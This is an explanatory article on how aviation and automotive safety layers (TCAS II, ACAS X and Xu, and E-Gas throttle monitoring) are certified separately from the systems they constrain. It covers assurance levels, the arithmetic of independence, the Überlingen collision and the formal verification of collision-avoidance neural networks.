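# Certifying a safety layer separately from the system it constrains, in aircraft and cars

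## What it means to approve a safety layer separately

Many aircraft and cars carry a small protective component that can overrule a larger and more capable one. For example, an automated car is in the middle lane of a motorway, and its path-planning software computes a steering command to move left. A second program, only a few pages long, compares every steering command with the readings of a side-facing radar, which shows a motorcycle just behind in the left lane. Moving left would bring the car within a fixed minimum distance of the motorcycle, so the second program discards the command and keeps the car in its lane. This program has no map or route and could not drive the car by itself.

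The path-planning software in this example is the decision layer, the part that chooses what the vehicle does. An autopilot, a neural network or a human pilot can also fill this role. The small program, together with its radar and its access to the steering, is the safety layer. Its monitor detects a dangerous state or command (here, the distance check). Its fallback is the simpler action that takes over when the monitor triggers (here, staying in lane). Some fallbacks are complete second controllers, and switching to one in flight is enough of a problem to have its own standard, ASTM F3269. The coverage of a safety layer is the set of conditions in which the monitor can detect trouble and the fallback can resolve it. This design covers the motorcycle case but not the lorry case, because staying in lane doesn't help when a lorry has stopped in that lane.

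Engineers develop the two layers with different degrees of rigour. Aviation grades functions by the worst effect their failure could have, using design assurance levels (DALs) that run from A, for a catastrophe, to E, for no effect on safety. The car industry's standard for electronic systems, ISO 26262, uses automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs), which run in the opposite direction, from A up to D, the strictest. Functions that need only ordinary quality management are rated QM, below A. An ASIL depends on how badly a malfunction could hurt someone, how often the vehicle is in a situation where the malfunction matters, and how easily a driver could still keep control. Carmakers may also divide one strict requirement between two components with lower grades. Such arrangements depend on independence, meaning that no single cause can defeat both the decision layer and the safety layer.

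Approving a safety layer separately therefore means accepting weaker evidence about the large system it constrains because the evidence about the small layer is strict. Who accepts the evidence depends on the kind of vehicle and the country.

### Who approves what

An aircraft design needs a type certificate, an authority's finding that the whole design meets the airworthiness rules. In the United States, the authority is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Its central rule for the systems of large aeroplanes, section 25.1309 of the federal aviation regulations, ties the permitted probability of a failure to the severity of its effect. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the FAA's guidance on that rule, explains that the rule covers equipment as installed on the aeroplane, both by itself and in relation to other systems. A protective function inside a flight-control computer therefore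 receives no certificate of its own. The manufacturer assigns it a development assurance level (DAL), gathers evidence for that level, and submits the evidence as part of the case for the aircraft.

The FAA approves some equipment separately from the aircraft. For certain articles, including collision avoidance units, it publishes a technical standard order (TSO), which is a minimum performance standard. A company that meets the TSO is authorised to build the article and mark it as meeting the standard. The authorisation does not cover installation, so someone still has to show that the unit works properly in a particular aircraft.

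The FAA approves an aircraft through a type certificate or an article under a TSO, and it approves software only as part of one of these. When people in the industry talk loosely of "certified software", they are usually referring to DO-178, an industry standard that sets out what developers must plan, review, test and record at each level. The FAA recognises DO-178 as one acceptable way to comply, and its own guidance on section 25.1309 is also voluntary. An applicant may propose another method but must still meet the rule. A program accepted in one aircraft needs a new assessment in the next, because the same malfunction may have a worse effect there.

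Cars fall under two different legal models. In Europe and many other countries, a national authority must grant type approval to a vehicle, or to a system such as its brakes, before the manufacturer may sell it. In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, issues no type approvals and certifies no vehicles, according to its *New Manufacturers Handbook* (2026). Manufacturers certify their own products against the federal safety standards, and the law requires them to exercise "reasonable care" in doing so. NHTSA can act afterwards through compliance tests, civil penalties and recalls. The test procedures in the federal standards govern the agency's own compliance testing, a position that NHTSA (2020) restated for vehicles with unusual designs.

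In November 1971 a maker of tow-truck bodies in Chattanooga wrote to NHTSA about the lack of any record that it had approved his lamp mountings. NHTSA answered that it does not "approve" vehicles or equipment. So when a carmaker in the United States gives its safety layer a strict ASIL and its planning software a lax one, it makes an engineering decision under a voluntary standard, and no authority has to agree with it before the car goes on sale.

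### Why the strict claim goes to the small component

Section 25.1309 requires that a catastrophic failure, meaning one that would kill several people and usually destroy the aeroplane, be "extremely improbable" and not result from any single failure. The FAA interprets "extremely improbable" as a probability on the order of 10⁻⁹ (one in a billion) per flight hour for each such failure condition.

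The figure goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s the British aviation authority put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, or 10⁻⁷ per flight hour. It then assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred potentially catastrophic system failures and gave each an equal share, 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. Because the figure rests on round numbers, it is only a rough budget, and the FAA warns that a calculated 10⁻⁹ does not settle compliance if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

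Testing alone cannot show that a system meets such a target. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli at NASA calculated in 1993 how long the tests would take. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight has a mean time to failure of about ten billion hours. If ten copies were tested at once, the first failure would take a billion hours on average, or about 114,000 years. With ten thousand copies, it would still take 114 years.

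Even a run of that length without a failure would be weak evidence. A system that fails once per billion hours on average has a 37 per cent chance of running for a billion hours without failing, and a system that fails twice as often has a chance of about 14 per cent.

One shortcut is to fix bugs as they appear, plot the falling failure rate and extrapolate. Butler and Finelli applied this method to published data from six programs. Under the most favourable assumption, that the trend continues unbroken, finding just the last bug that had to be removed would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

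Engineers can check a small component without waiting for it to fail. The FAA still accepts exhaustive testing and direct inspection for simple systems with few functions. Suppose a monitor takes three readings, each with 256 possible values, and keeps no memory of earlier ones. It has about 16.8 million possible inputs, and a test rig that tries a thousand per second can get through them all in under five hours. No rig could test every possible input to a program that takes in camera images. For complex systems, the FAA accepts development assurance instead of exhaustive tests. This is a disciplined process for finding errors in requirements, design and code, and it is more rigorous where a malfunction would have worse consequences.

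Mathematical proof, the other option, is also easier for small pieces of software. Johnson and Butler observed in *Design for Validation* that formal specification and verification are tractable only if designers plan for them. A safety layer whose code was intertwined with the rest of the software would be no easier to prove correct than the rest.

If a system is simple enough, an engineer might also argue that it has no design faults at all. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) starts from the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system ran on about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody thought that much software could plausibly be called faultless, so it was required to fail on no more than one demand in a thousand. The secondary system was hard-wired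 and did far less, so one might have argued that it had no design faults. Littlewood and Rushby call such a component "possibly perfect". Engineers can assess the probability that it contains any dangerous fault, rather than how often it fails, and proofs and exhaustive tests bear directly on that probability.

The case for approving the safety layer separately is stronger when the decision layer is a learned component, whose behaviour comes from training data rather than written requirements. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), from the US National Academies, compares a 5 per cent error rate on a standard image-recognition test, which it counts as excellent, with the failure rates below 10⁻⁹ per hour that critical subsystems achieve. The comparison is rough because one rate is per image and the other per hour, and a vehicle captures many images of the same object.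 Even so, the committee thought the gap was so wide that statistical learning alone was essentially unable to close it. How far a monitor can lower the DAL of a learned component is a separate and harder question.

Separate approval can also reduce the work of certifying updates. For any modification of a certificated aeroplane, the FAA expects at least an assessment of its effect on the existing safety analysis, which may simply conclude that the analysis still holds. A manufacturer whose strictest claims rest on an unchanged safety layer has a fair chance of reaching that conclusion, while one whose strictest claims rest on the decision software has to renew the strictest evidence with every release.

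### The arithmetic of independence

Suppose that a decision layer makes one error per 1,000 hours that would be catastrophic if nothing intervened. The target is 10⁻⁹ per hour. The safety layer may then miss at most one such error in a million:

10⁻³ per hour × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁹ per hour

The FAA makes a similar calculation for equipment failures that stay hidden. If a protective part has a one-in-a-thousand chance of having failed unnoticed, the failure it guards against may occur no more than about once per million hours. For software, the calculation is only an illustration, because standards assign software a level of rigour (a DAL or an ASIL) rather than a failure rate. Nobody infers "one miss in a million" from a program having been developed to level A.

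The multiplication is valid only if the two layers fail independently. Let one decision-layer error in a hundred have a cause that also blinds the safety layer, say a fault in a sensor that feeds both. The safety layer catches none of those errors, so the joint rate is at least

10⁻³ per hour × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵ per hour,

or one catastrophe per 100,000 hours, ten thousand times the target. Better monitoring logic does nothing for this number. A monitor that never missed an error it could see would leave the rate at 10⁻⁵, and the only cure is to make the shared causes rarer, until they too account for no more than about one error in a million.

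Littlewood and Rushby give the general form:

joint failure rate ≤ M + F × P

M is the rate of failures from mechanisms that the layers share, F is the decision layer's failure rate from all other causes, and P is the probability that the monitor contains a fault that could make it miss a dangerous failure. They regard a P of one in a thousand as a modest and plausible claim. Multiplying it by the failure rate of the decision layer above gives 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is still a thousand times too high. To reach 10⁻⁹ with such a monitor, the decision layer must fail no more than once per million hours, and M must be negligible. By this calculation, a good monitor makes a decision layer acceptable only if that layer is already good.

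The two probabilities can be multiplied because whether the monitor contains a fault is settled before the vehicle moves and does not depend on how difficult a particular moment is. The same reasoning does not hold for the failure probabilities of two ordinary programs, since inputs that make one fail tend to be hard for the other as well. In the best-known experiment on the subject, which Butler and Finelli recount, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of one program written separately and ran them on a million inputs. Coincident errors were far more common than independence would predict, enough to reject independence at the 99 per cent level.

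Testing also cannot establish that failures are independent at the rates that matter. Butler and Finelli imagine three versions of a program that each fail once per 10,000 hours, while coincident failures occur once per 100,000 hours. A year of testing would most likely show no coincident failures. An analyst who inferred independence from that result would calculate a system failure rate of 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is too low by a factor of more than 300.

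The FAA's guidance addresses this difficulty by defining a "single failure" to include any set of failures that the applicant cannot show to be independent, which puts the burden of proof on the applicant. The guidance lists common causes to look for, including lost power, sensors that supply several systems, and mistakes in the requirements, and it specifically mentions events that damage both a system and its safeguard. A design generally fails the rule if one cause can disable both the decision layer and the safety layer with catastrophic results, however rare that cause is.

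A safety layer can be linked to the system it checks through logic rather than hardware, as an in-flight emergency in February 2005 showed. According to Littlewood and Rushby, an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost two engines over Europe because their feed tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers managed fuel transfer, and the aircraft gave control to whichever it rated healthier. The computer in control had a fault that kept its commands from reaching the pumps. A separate unit measured fuel levels independently and could raise a low-fuel warning. But the warning computer was designed to ignore that unit unless both fuel computers had failed, probably to avoid false alarms. The same faulty criterion for a "healthy" fuel computer had therefore disabled the fuel transfer and blocked the warning. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam.

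### Two sets of assumptions

Assessors judge the safety layer as if the decision layer could do anything. For example, they assume the path planner will steer towards a motorcycle and check what happens then. The evidence for the safety layer therefore remains valid when a new version of the planner is released. Assessors judge the decision layer as if the safety layer will work. When an applicant classifies a failure, the FAA lets it take into account alleviating factors, such as another system that continues to perform a similar function. A steering error that the safety layer reliably stops is a nuisance rather than a catastrophe, and the milder classification requires a lower level of rigour. However, the applicant must also consider the case in which both layers fail, and that combination has to meet the full target.

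"Anything" covers the content of the commands but not their frequency. If the decision layer errs once per 1,000 hours and the safety layer misses one error in a million, the joint rate is 10⁻⁹ per hour, which meets the target. If an update makes the decision layer less cautious and it then errs once per 100 hours, the joint rate rises to 10⁻⁸, ten times the target, even though the safety layer is unchanged and still passes every test. An update can also take the vehicle into situations the safety layer doesn't cover, such as higher speeds or denser traffic, where the fallback no longer works. The evidence about the safety layer can therefore remain valid but no longer support the original conclusion.

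A safety layer can do harm even when the decision layer has made no mistake. Littlewood and Rushby describe an Airbus A300 that went into a series of stalls in May 1997. A monitor on board treated any roll reading above 40 degrees per second as implausible, and therefore as a sign of a faulty data connection. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, but the monitor triggered an automatic reset, which blanked the pilots' main instrument displays while they were trying to recover. The monitor met its specification, but the specification relied on a poor sign of a faulty connection.

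No second layer catches a monitor's false alarms. Littlewood and Rushby estimate that where false alarms have serious consequences, the chance that the monitor could ever raise one may have to be as low as one in a million, compared with one in a thousand for ever missing a danger. The requirement can be looser if extensive testing shows that false alarms would be rare anyway. A more sensitive monitor misses fewer dangers but interferes more often, and each unwanted intervention gives designers a reason to narrow its authority or switch it off.

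The decision layer qualified for a lower level of rigour in a vehicle with a particular safety layer fitted and active. If a manufacturer changes or disconnects that safety layer, the evidence for the decision layer no longer supports using it, even though the decision layer's code has not changed.

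## Airborne collision avoidance: equipment approved apart from whatever flies the aircraft

Since the early 1990s, airliners have carried a separately approved safety layer, the Traffic alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS II), which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes dangerously close. The decision layer is everything that normally keeps aircraft apart: the crew, the autopilot, the flight-management computer that follows the planned route, and the controllers on the ground. At least 25,000 aircraft have TCAS II, according to the *ACAS Guide* (2025), a handbook from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic management organisation.

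After two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956, killing 128 people, manufacturers built prototype collision avoidance systems. These worked in staged encounters, but in busy airspace they would have raised so many unnecessary alarms that crews would have stopped trusting them. A collision over San Diego in 1978 led the FAA to start the TCAS programme, and another over Cerritos, California, in 1986 led Congress to require the equipment.

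### From a radio reply to a climb instruction

TCAS II queries nearby aircraft about once a second through their transponders, the radio devices that already reply to air traffic control radar. It calculates the distance to another aircraft from the delay before the reply arrives, and the reply contains that aircraft's altitude. The unit compares successive replies to work out how fast the two aircraft are converging.

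It then estimates how long they have until their closest approach. In the simplest form this is distance divided by closing speed. John Morrel, a scientist at the Bendix company, proposed using time in 1956, because an alert at a fixed distance gives much less warning of a fast jet than of a light aircraft. But time alone works badly when aircraft drift together slowly. At a closing speed of 36 knots, two aircraft with 35 seconds to go are only 0.35 nautical miles apart, and a slight turn by either could bring them together at once. TCAS II therefore uses a modified time:

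τ = (r − D²/r) / c

Here r is the distance, c is the closing speed and D is a safety distance that increases with altitude. Between 20,000 and 42,000 feet, D is 1.1 nautical miles and the threshold for τ is 35 seconds. Two jets closing at 900 knots reach the threshold when they are 8.9 nautical miles apart, and the slow pair reach the threshold at 1.3 nautical miles.

A similar test applies to altitude. If both tests pass in the same one-second cycle, the unit issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to the crew to change or hold their vertical speed. A traffic advisory, which only helps the crew look for the other aircraft, usually comes some seconds earlier.

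To choose the instruction, TCAS II projects its own aircraft's path for a climb and for a descent, each at 1,500 feet per minute. It normally picks the direction that leaves more vertical distance at the closest approach, with a bias against crossing the other aircraft's altitude. It then picks the gentlest manoeuvre that achieves a target separation of 300 to 700 feet, depending on altitude. Each projection assumes that the pilot starts to respond after five seconds and that the aircraft then accelerates vertically at a quarter of g.

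With 35 seconds to go, a pilot in level flight who responds as assumed gains about 710 feet, and the target at that altitude is 600 feet. Each further second of hesitation reduces the gain by 25 feet, so if the other aircraft does nothing, the pilot can hesitate for about four extra seconds and still reach the target by following the first instruction. The unit recalculates every second and can then issue an instruction for a steeper climb.

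If both aircraft have TCAS II, the two units must not send both aircraft in the same vertical direction. The first unit to declare a threat chooses a direction and transmits a restriction, such as "do not pass above", and the second chooses the opposite direction. If both choose the same direction simultaneously, the unit on the aircraft with the higher transponder address reverses its instruction.

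TCAS II cannot detect an aircraft without a working transponder. It gives no resolution advisories below about 1,000 feet above the ground, and ground-proximity warnings take priority over its advisories. In September 2006 a Boeing 737 and an Embraer Legacy collided head-on over Brazil, killing all 154 people on the Boeing. The Embraer's transponder had stopped working without its crew noticing. As a result, the Boeing's TCAS II could not detect the Embraer, and the Embraer's own unit was on standby, so a single fault disabled the protection on both aircraft.

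### What the equipment approval leaves out

TCAS II has its own performance standard, DO-185B, and its own FAA technical standard order, TSO-C119. Four companies make the equipment, and all their units contain the same collision avoidance logic. The logic uses transponder replies and the aircraft's own altitude data, and its calculation is the same whether a pilot, an autopilot or a controller's mistake put the aircraft on a collision course. A manufacturer can therefore release new autopilot or flight-management software without getting the collision avoidance unit approved again.

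Installation needs a further approval. *Airworthiness Approval of Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance Systems (TCAS II)* (2017), the FAA's guidance for installing units that already meet the TSO, covers compatibility between pieces of equipment, the aircraft's performance, and connections to other aircraft systems. For example, some aircraft cannot climb fast enough at high altitude or with flaps and wheels down for landing, so the applicant must determine during certification of each aircraft type whether the unit should withhold climb instructions in those conditions. An update that changed the altitude data sent to TCAS II would also matter to the installer, even if the unit itself stayed the same.

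In *Collision Avoidance Systems*, Maggard (2023) told equipment makers on the FAA's behalf that a missing or incorrect resolution advisory counts as "hazardous", one step below catastrophic. Software that could cause one without warning the crew must therefore meet level B, the second strictest. The FAA regards TCAS II as a supplement to the pilot, who has the primary responsibility for avoiding collisions. It accepts higher failure probabilities than usual for level B because pilots can look out of the window and controllers also keep aircraft apart. The decision layer is thus part of the reason the safety layer faces looser requirements. Those requirements are not loose enough to class a silent loss of TCAS II as minor, though Maggard complained that some applicants and certification offices were still doing so.

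The separation is weaker on aircraft whose autopilot can fly the advisory. Airbus fits this function to all A350s and A380s and to newly built A320s and A330s, and EUROCAE, a European standards body, has written a specification for it. The autopilot must begin the manoeuvre within three to five seconds, and the later it begins, the harder the aircraft must accelerate. Because the autopilot has become part of the fallback, an update that slowed its response would weaken the protection even if the TCAS II code stayed the same.

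### Simulated encounters and the risk ratio

Collisions are too rare to measure the benefit of TCAS II directly, so engineers use simulation. They build an encounter model, a statistical description of how aircraft come close to one another in a particular airspace, and generate large numbers of artificial encounters from it. They run each one with and without the equipment and count the near mid-air collisions, in which the aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The result is a risk ratio:

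risk ratio = risk of collision with the equipment / risk of collision without it

A perfect system would score 0 per cent and a useless one 100 per cent. The numerator includes collisions the equipment fails to prevent and those it causes by moving an aircraft that would otherwise have passed safely.

In 2009, MIT Lincoln Laboratory used a model of American airspace to calculate risk ratios for version 7.1 of TCAS II, the current version. The ratio was 1.59 per cent when both crews followed their instructions, 9.61 per cent when one crew did not respond, and 12.29 per cent against an aircraft without TCAS II. EUROCONTROL gives 4.9 per cent from a later European study, so the logic removes about nineteen collisions in twenty. These figures are not directly comparable, because a risk ratio depends on the modelled airspace and the assumptions about pilots. The American model produced lower risk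 ratios than a recent European one but a higher overall rate of near collisions.

Collision avoidance equipment that fails to prevent one collision in twenty is tolerable because controllers and crews rarely let aircraft get onto a collision course. That failure rate would be too high if the equipment backed up a decision layer that routinely let this happen.

Crews also respond less reliably than the standard model assumes. EUROCONTROL collected radar data on about nine million flight hours over the busiest part of Europe and found 1,242 first advisories, or one every 7,250 hours. Eight seconds after the instruction, crews were correctly following only 55 per cent of the advisories assessed. The other responses were too weak, excessive or in the wrong direction. Many of these encounters would have ended safely anyway, and a weak response is better than none, so the figure cannot simply replace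 the assumption in the risk calculation, but it suggests that 1.59 per cent is a best case.

### Überlingen

On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev 154 and a Boeing 757 were converging near Überlingen in southern Germany. Both carried version 7.0 of TCAS II, and the two units coordinated as designed, instructing the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. A controller who did not know about these instructions told the Tupolev's crew to descend. They followed the controller, the Boeing's crew followed TCAS II, and the aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board the two planes.

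The assumption that both pilots would comply had failed, and the logic could not handle this adequately. Version 7.0 could reverse an instruction that was not working, but it failed to do so when two aircraft converging in altitude stayed within 100 feet of each other. If one aircraft descends against its instruction while the other descends as instructed, they can stay that close in altitude until they collide. Carrying two units did not help, because both contained the same logic.

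Seventeen months before Überlingen, a Boeing 747 crew near Yaizu in Japan followed a controller's instruction to descend instead of their advisory to climb, while a DC-10 descended as its own unit instructed. Late evasive manoeuvres prevented a collision but injured 100 of the 677 people aboard the two aircraft. In the five years after Überlingen, the same gap in the logic appeared in eight more encounters in European airspace.

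Version 7.1 detects this kind of vertical chase. If one aircraft is not complying, the logic reverses the instruction to the crew that is complying and changes the other instruction to match. It waits until at least ten seconds after the first advisory, to give the crew time to respond. It also requires that at least four seconds remain, because a later reversal would probably come too late for the crew to follow. This works even when only one of the two aircraft has version 7.1.

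A second change, in version 7.1, replaced the announcement "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" with "Level off, level off". The old wording was meant to make pilots reduce their rate of climb or descent, but did not say which way to adjust. A study found 15 cases in French airspace in 2004 and 2005 in which pilots did the opposite.

Pilots must now follow a resolution advisory even if it contradicts air traffic control, as it did for the Tupolev's crew, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre against it. Once a crew reports an advisory, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's flight path. These rules cannot guarantee that pilots will comply, as the 55 per cent figure shows. A similar assumption about how crews would react to an automatic system later proved wrong on the Boeing 737 MAX.

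The standard for version 7.1 appeared in 2008, and Europe made the version compulsory in December 2015, more than 13 years after the collision. A fault in a separately approved safety layer stays in service until the whole fleet has been updated.

The average risk ratio would hardly have revealed this fault, because a defect confined to an unusual geometry has little effect on an average over all encounters. In the MIT Lincoln Laboratory study, replacing version 7.0 with 7.1 reduced the ratio for encounters with one unresponsive crew only from 9.85 to 9.61 per cent. Another MIT Lincoln Laboratory study therefore generated encounters intended to make the logic fail, and examined the failures instead of computing a single score. A safety layer needs both an estimate of how much it helps and a search for the cases where it fails.

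### ACAS X: computing the rules

Engineers wrote the rules of TCAS II by hand and revised them in response to accidents and operational experience. In 2009 the FAA began funding a successor, ACAS X, in which a computer works out the rules in advance. The version for airliners is ACAS Xa.

Its designers describe an encounter as a Markov decision process, a model in which the next situation depends by chance on the present situation and the action taken. They assign a very high cost to a collision and smaller costs to alerts, reversals and other disruptions. An optimisation method, dynamic programming, then calculates the expected cost of every action in every situation. In general form:

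Q(s, a) = C(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × min Q(s′, a′)

Q(s, a) is the total expected cost of taking action a in situation s. C(s, a) is the immediate cost, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that situation s′ follows. The sum runs over all possible next situations, and the minimum reflects the assumption that the system will next take the action a′ with the lowest expected cost. Repeating this calculation, in effect working backwards from the closest approach, fills a table with these costs. For ACAS Xa, the table has five dimensions: time to closest approach, relative altitude, the vertical speeds of the two aircraft, and the advisory already in force.

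All of this happens on the ground. In flight, the unit estimates the situation about once a second, looks up the costs, adds others for factors such as low altitude, and chooses the action with the lowest expected cost, which is often to do nothing. The estimate allows for sensor errors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the situation has a 75 per cent chance of being harmless, in which case silence has a cost of 2 and a climb instruction 10, and a 25 per cent chance of being dangerous, in which case silence has a cost of 60 and a climb instruction 12. The expected cost is then 16.5 for silence and 10.5 for the climb instruction, so the unit tells the crew to climb although the situation is probably harmless. The unit does not learn or choose at random in flight, and the same inputs always produce the same instruction.

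In European simulations covering 12 million flight hours, ACAS Xa issued 638 resolution advisories, compared with 1,624 for TCAS II. The risk ratio fell from 4.9 per cent to between 3.7 and 4.2 per cent, depending on whether the other aircraft was broadcasting its position. When one pilot ignored the instruction, safety improved by about 47 per cent. American studies also found an improvement of about 20 per cent.

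Between 5,000 and 13,500 feet, TCAS II did slightly better than ACAS Xa's optimised table when both aircraft had collision avoidance equipment. ACAS Xa also gave no alert in 15 per cent of very close encounters, compared with 3 per cent for TCAS II. The aircraft in these encounters were all converging very slowly, and the simulations showed no loss of safety from the missing alerts. The evaluators had to run the encounters to find such behaviour, because no rule in the design would have revealed it.

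ACAS X shows that authorities will accept a safety layer whose rules no person wrote. Its narrow task makes this easier. The unit chooses from a short list of vertical instructions based on a few measured quantities, and its outputs have the same form as those of TCAS II, so testers can run both through the same encounters. According to the scope statement published by GlobalSpec, the ACAS X performance standard requires a manufacturer to meet every interoperability requirement, but lets it depart from requirements tied to a particular implementation if it proves equivalent performance.

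The evaluation model is also explicit, so critics can question specific assumptions, such as whether its pilots respond too promptly or whether it contains enough encounters in which aircraft converge slowly. These questions matter more when the table is optimised, because it will be tuned to any mistake in the model used to compute it, and a test on the same model will not expose the mistake. European tests on separate encounters and recorded radar tracks were therefore more informative than another run on the American model would have been.

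### Neural networks in place of the table

ACAS Xu, the version for larger unmanned aircraft, can also order turns, which makes its table much bigger. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) gives the size as over 2 gigabytes, too much for older avionics, and describes a proposed replacement of 45 neural networks that takes up about 3 megabytes.

Each of the 45 networks covers one combination of five previous advisories and nine intervals of time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. It takes five inputs describing the horizontal geometry and the speeds, and passes them through six layers of 50 artificial neurons. It then scores five possible advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Each network contains about 13,300 adjustable numbers, for a total of about 600,000. In simulations reported by *Deep Neural Network Compression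 for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018), the networks performed as well as the table they were trained to imitate.

Simulation can sample only some of the inputs, and a network might give a dangerous answer on the others. These networks therefore became a standard test case for formal verification. Reluplex, a tool published in 2017, can prove that a network's output has a stated property for every input in a chosen region. A typical property is that a network never ranks "clear of conflict" first when an intruder is directly ahead and approaching. Such a proof is much stronger than a test result, but it covers only the regions and properties that someone specified.

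A proof about one instruction also does not show that the aircraft will stay apart. Each instruction changes the flight path, which changes the next input and may bring a different network into use. To rule out a collision, a proof has to cover this loop for the whole encounter, including the other aircraft's movements. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* pointed out that no one had proved the networks would prevent a collision from every starting position.

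Researchers are still looking for a form of the lookup table that is small enough to carry on aircraft and easier to certify. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) discusses the limits of neural networks and proposes storing the table as a graph of yes-or-no tests. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) keeps the networks and studies how a safety net, acting as a second safety layer, could help to certify them. Those networks are open-source demonstrations based on early prototypes of ACAS X. The approvals granted to ACAS Xa rest on the table, and proofs about such research models do not amount to an approval of equipment.

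### Approval and use in 2026

The FAA issued a technical standard order for ACAS Xa, TSO-C219, in February 2020 and stopped accepting new applications for TCAS II units in March 2022. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets global aviation standards, allowed ACAS Xa as an alternative to TCAS II from 3 November 2022 through *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV*. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/343* (2025) has allowed operators to use the system in European airspace since March 2025.

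ACAS Xa was permitted well before it came into use. In September 2023, Maggard reported that the FAA had not certified any ACAS Xa equipment and that no company had applied. In April 2025, EUROCONTROL still could not say when the first equipped aircraft would fly in Europe. The International Federation of Airworthiness has since described ACAS Xa as in service and replacing TCAS II as airlines renew their avionics. If so, the change is recent, and most airliners probably still use TCAS II.

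Unmanned aircraft have no pilot on board to look out for traffic, so they need more than a collision alarm. Detect-and-avoid equipment meets this need by combining sensors, alerts and guidance for a remote pilot. It first suggests how to keep well clear of other traffic and orders an avoidance manoeuvre only if that fails. With an air-to-air radar, it can also detect aircraft that have no transponder, which TCAS II cannot. As of April 2025, EUROCONTROL knew of no approval of ACAS Xu for European airspace. In the United States, the FAA has separate equipment approvals for the detect-and-avoid system and its radar. The FAA updated both in February 2026 and added a class of radar designed to support ACAS Xu, according to the trade publication Unmanned Airspace.

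If the remote pilot does not respond, a detect-and-avoid system can fly the manoeuvre itself, much as automatic ground collision avoidance does in some fighter aircraft. For ACAS Xu this automatic response is optional, and its requirements are in the detect-and-avoid standard, not the one for the collision avoidance unit. For ACAS sXu, the version for small drones, automatic response is the norm, and the manoeuvre is expected to begin within one second, compared with the five seconds allowed for an airline pilot.

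## Electronic throttles: how carmakers split a safety requirement

The safety layer that guards a car's accelerator is mostly a set of routines inside the engine control unit, often on the same processor as the software it checks. It is less separate than a TCAS II unit, which has its own computer, antennas and FAA standard, but carmakers still rely on it when they develop most of the engine software to an ordinary standard.

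Carmakers needed a safety layer once they removed the accelerator cable. With a cable, the pedal pulled open the throttle (the flap that lets air into the engine), and the electronics matched fuel and ignition to the incoming air. With an electronic throttle, the pedal is only a sensor. Software decides how much torque (turning force) the engine should produce and sets air, fuel and ignition together. *Electronic Throttle Control* (Mauser and Thurner, 1999), a study for the supplier Siemens, lists lower fuel consumption, lower emissions and easier cruise control among the benefits. But a fault in the software or the processor can open the throttle while the driver's foot is off the pedal.

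The German carmakers Volkswagen, Audi, Daimler, BMW and Porsche worked with their suppliers on a shared design called E-Gas and released its first version in 2002, according to *Sichere Software im Antriebsstrang* (Drenkhahn, 2017), a lecture by an engineer at the supplier Schaeffler. The textbook design puts the monitor on its own processor, and Drenkhahn describes E-Gas as the cheaper variant that the car industry adopted.

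E-Gas depends on reducing torque as an easy fallback. A driver whose engine loses power can usually coast to the roadside and brake. The E-Gas hazard analysis, as summarised in *E-gas Monitoring Concept* (2019), therefore rates only unintended acceleration as a safety matter, at ASIL B. It rates missing acceleration and unintended or missing deceleration as QM.

Unintended acceleration can kill, but it is rated B rather than higher because the driver can normally control the car by braking. Drenkhahn gives the example of driving on a rural road, which is common and where a crash could cause life-threatening injuries. If the driver had no good way to keep control, the same exposure and severity would give a D. The B rating therefore assumes an alert driver and brakes that can overcome the engine.

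### One faulty command, three levels

Level 1 of E-Gas runs the engine, level 2 checks the torque, and level 3 checks the processor. The Porsche patent *Safety concept in electronic throttle control of internal combustion engine controllers* (Gruenter, 2011) gives typical timings for levels 1 and 2. The torque figures in the following example are invented.

A driver at 50 km/h presses the pedal lightly, requesting 80 newton metres (Nm) of torque. A fault in level 1 turns this request into a command for 200 Nm. Level 1 repeats its calculation about every millisecond, so the throttle starts to open almost at once.

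Level 2 runs every 40 milliseconds. It reads the pedal position independently and calculates the maximum permissible torque for that position, which is 80 Nm here. It then estimates the engine's actual torque from the air flow, engine speed, fuel mixture, ignition timing and number of cylinders firing. The estimate is never exact, so the limit needs a margin. Saab's service information page *Fuel shut-off* lists a fuel cut at 30 Nm above the maximum permissible torque. With that margin, the limit in the example is 110 Nm. The estimate is about 200 Nm, so level 2 adds one to a fault counter.

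Level 2 does not act yet, because if it did, a single bad reading would cut the power for no reason. Suppose it acts when the counter reaches 12. The twelfth check comes between 440 and 480 milliseconds after the excess torque began, close to the half-second that Gruenter gives as typical. Level 2 then closes the throttle as far as a mechanical stop, which leaves a small gap for air. By this point, the extra 120 Nm has sped up a 1.5-tonne car in second gear by about 4 km/h.

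Now suppose the processor itself has a fault that makes some of its calculations wrong. Level 2 runs on the same processor, so it may wrongly calculate that 200 Nm is within the limit. Level 3 covers this case with a separate monitoring chip. The chip keeps sending the processor questions, each of which requires a particular test calculation, and the processor must return the right answer on time. After several wrong or late answers, the chip cuts power to the throttle motor, which it can do without the processor, and a spring closes the throttle.

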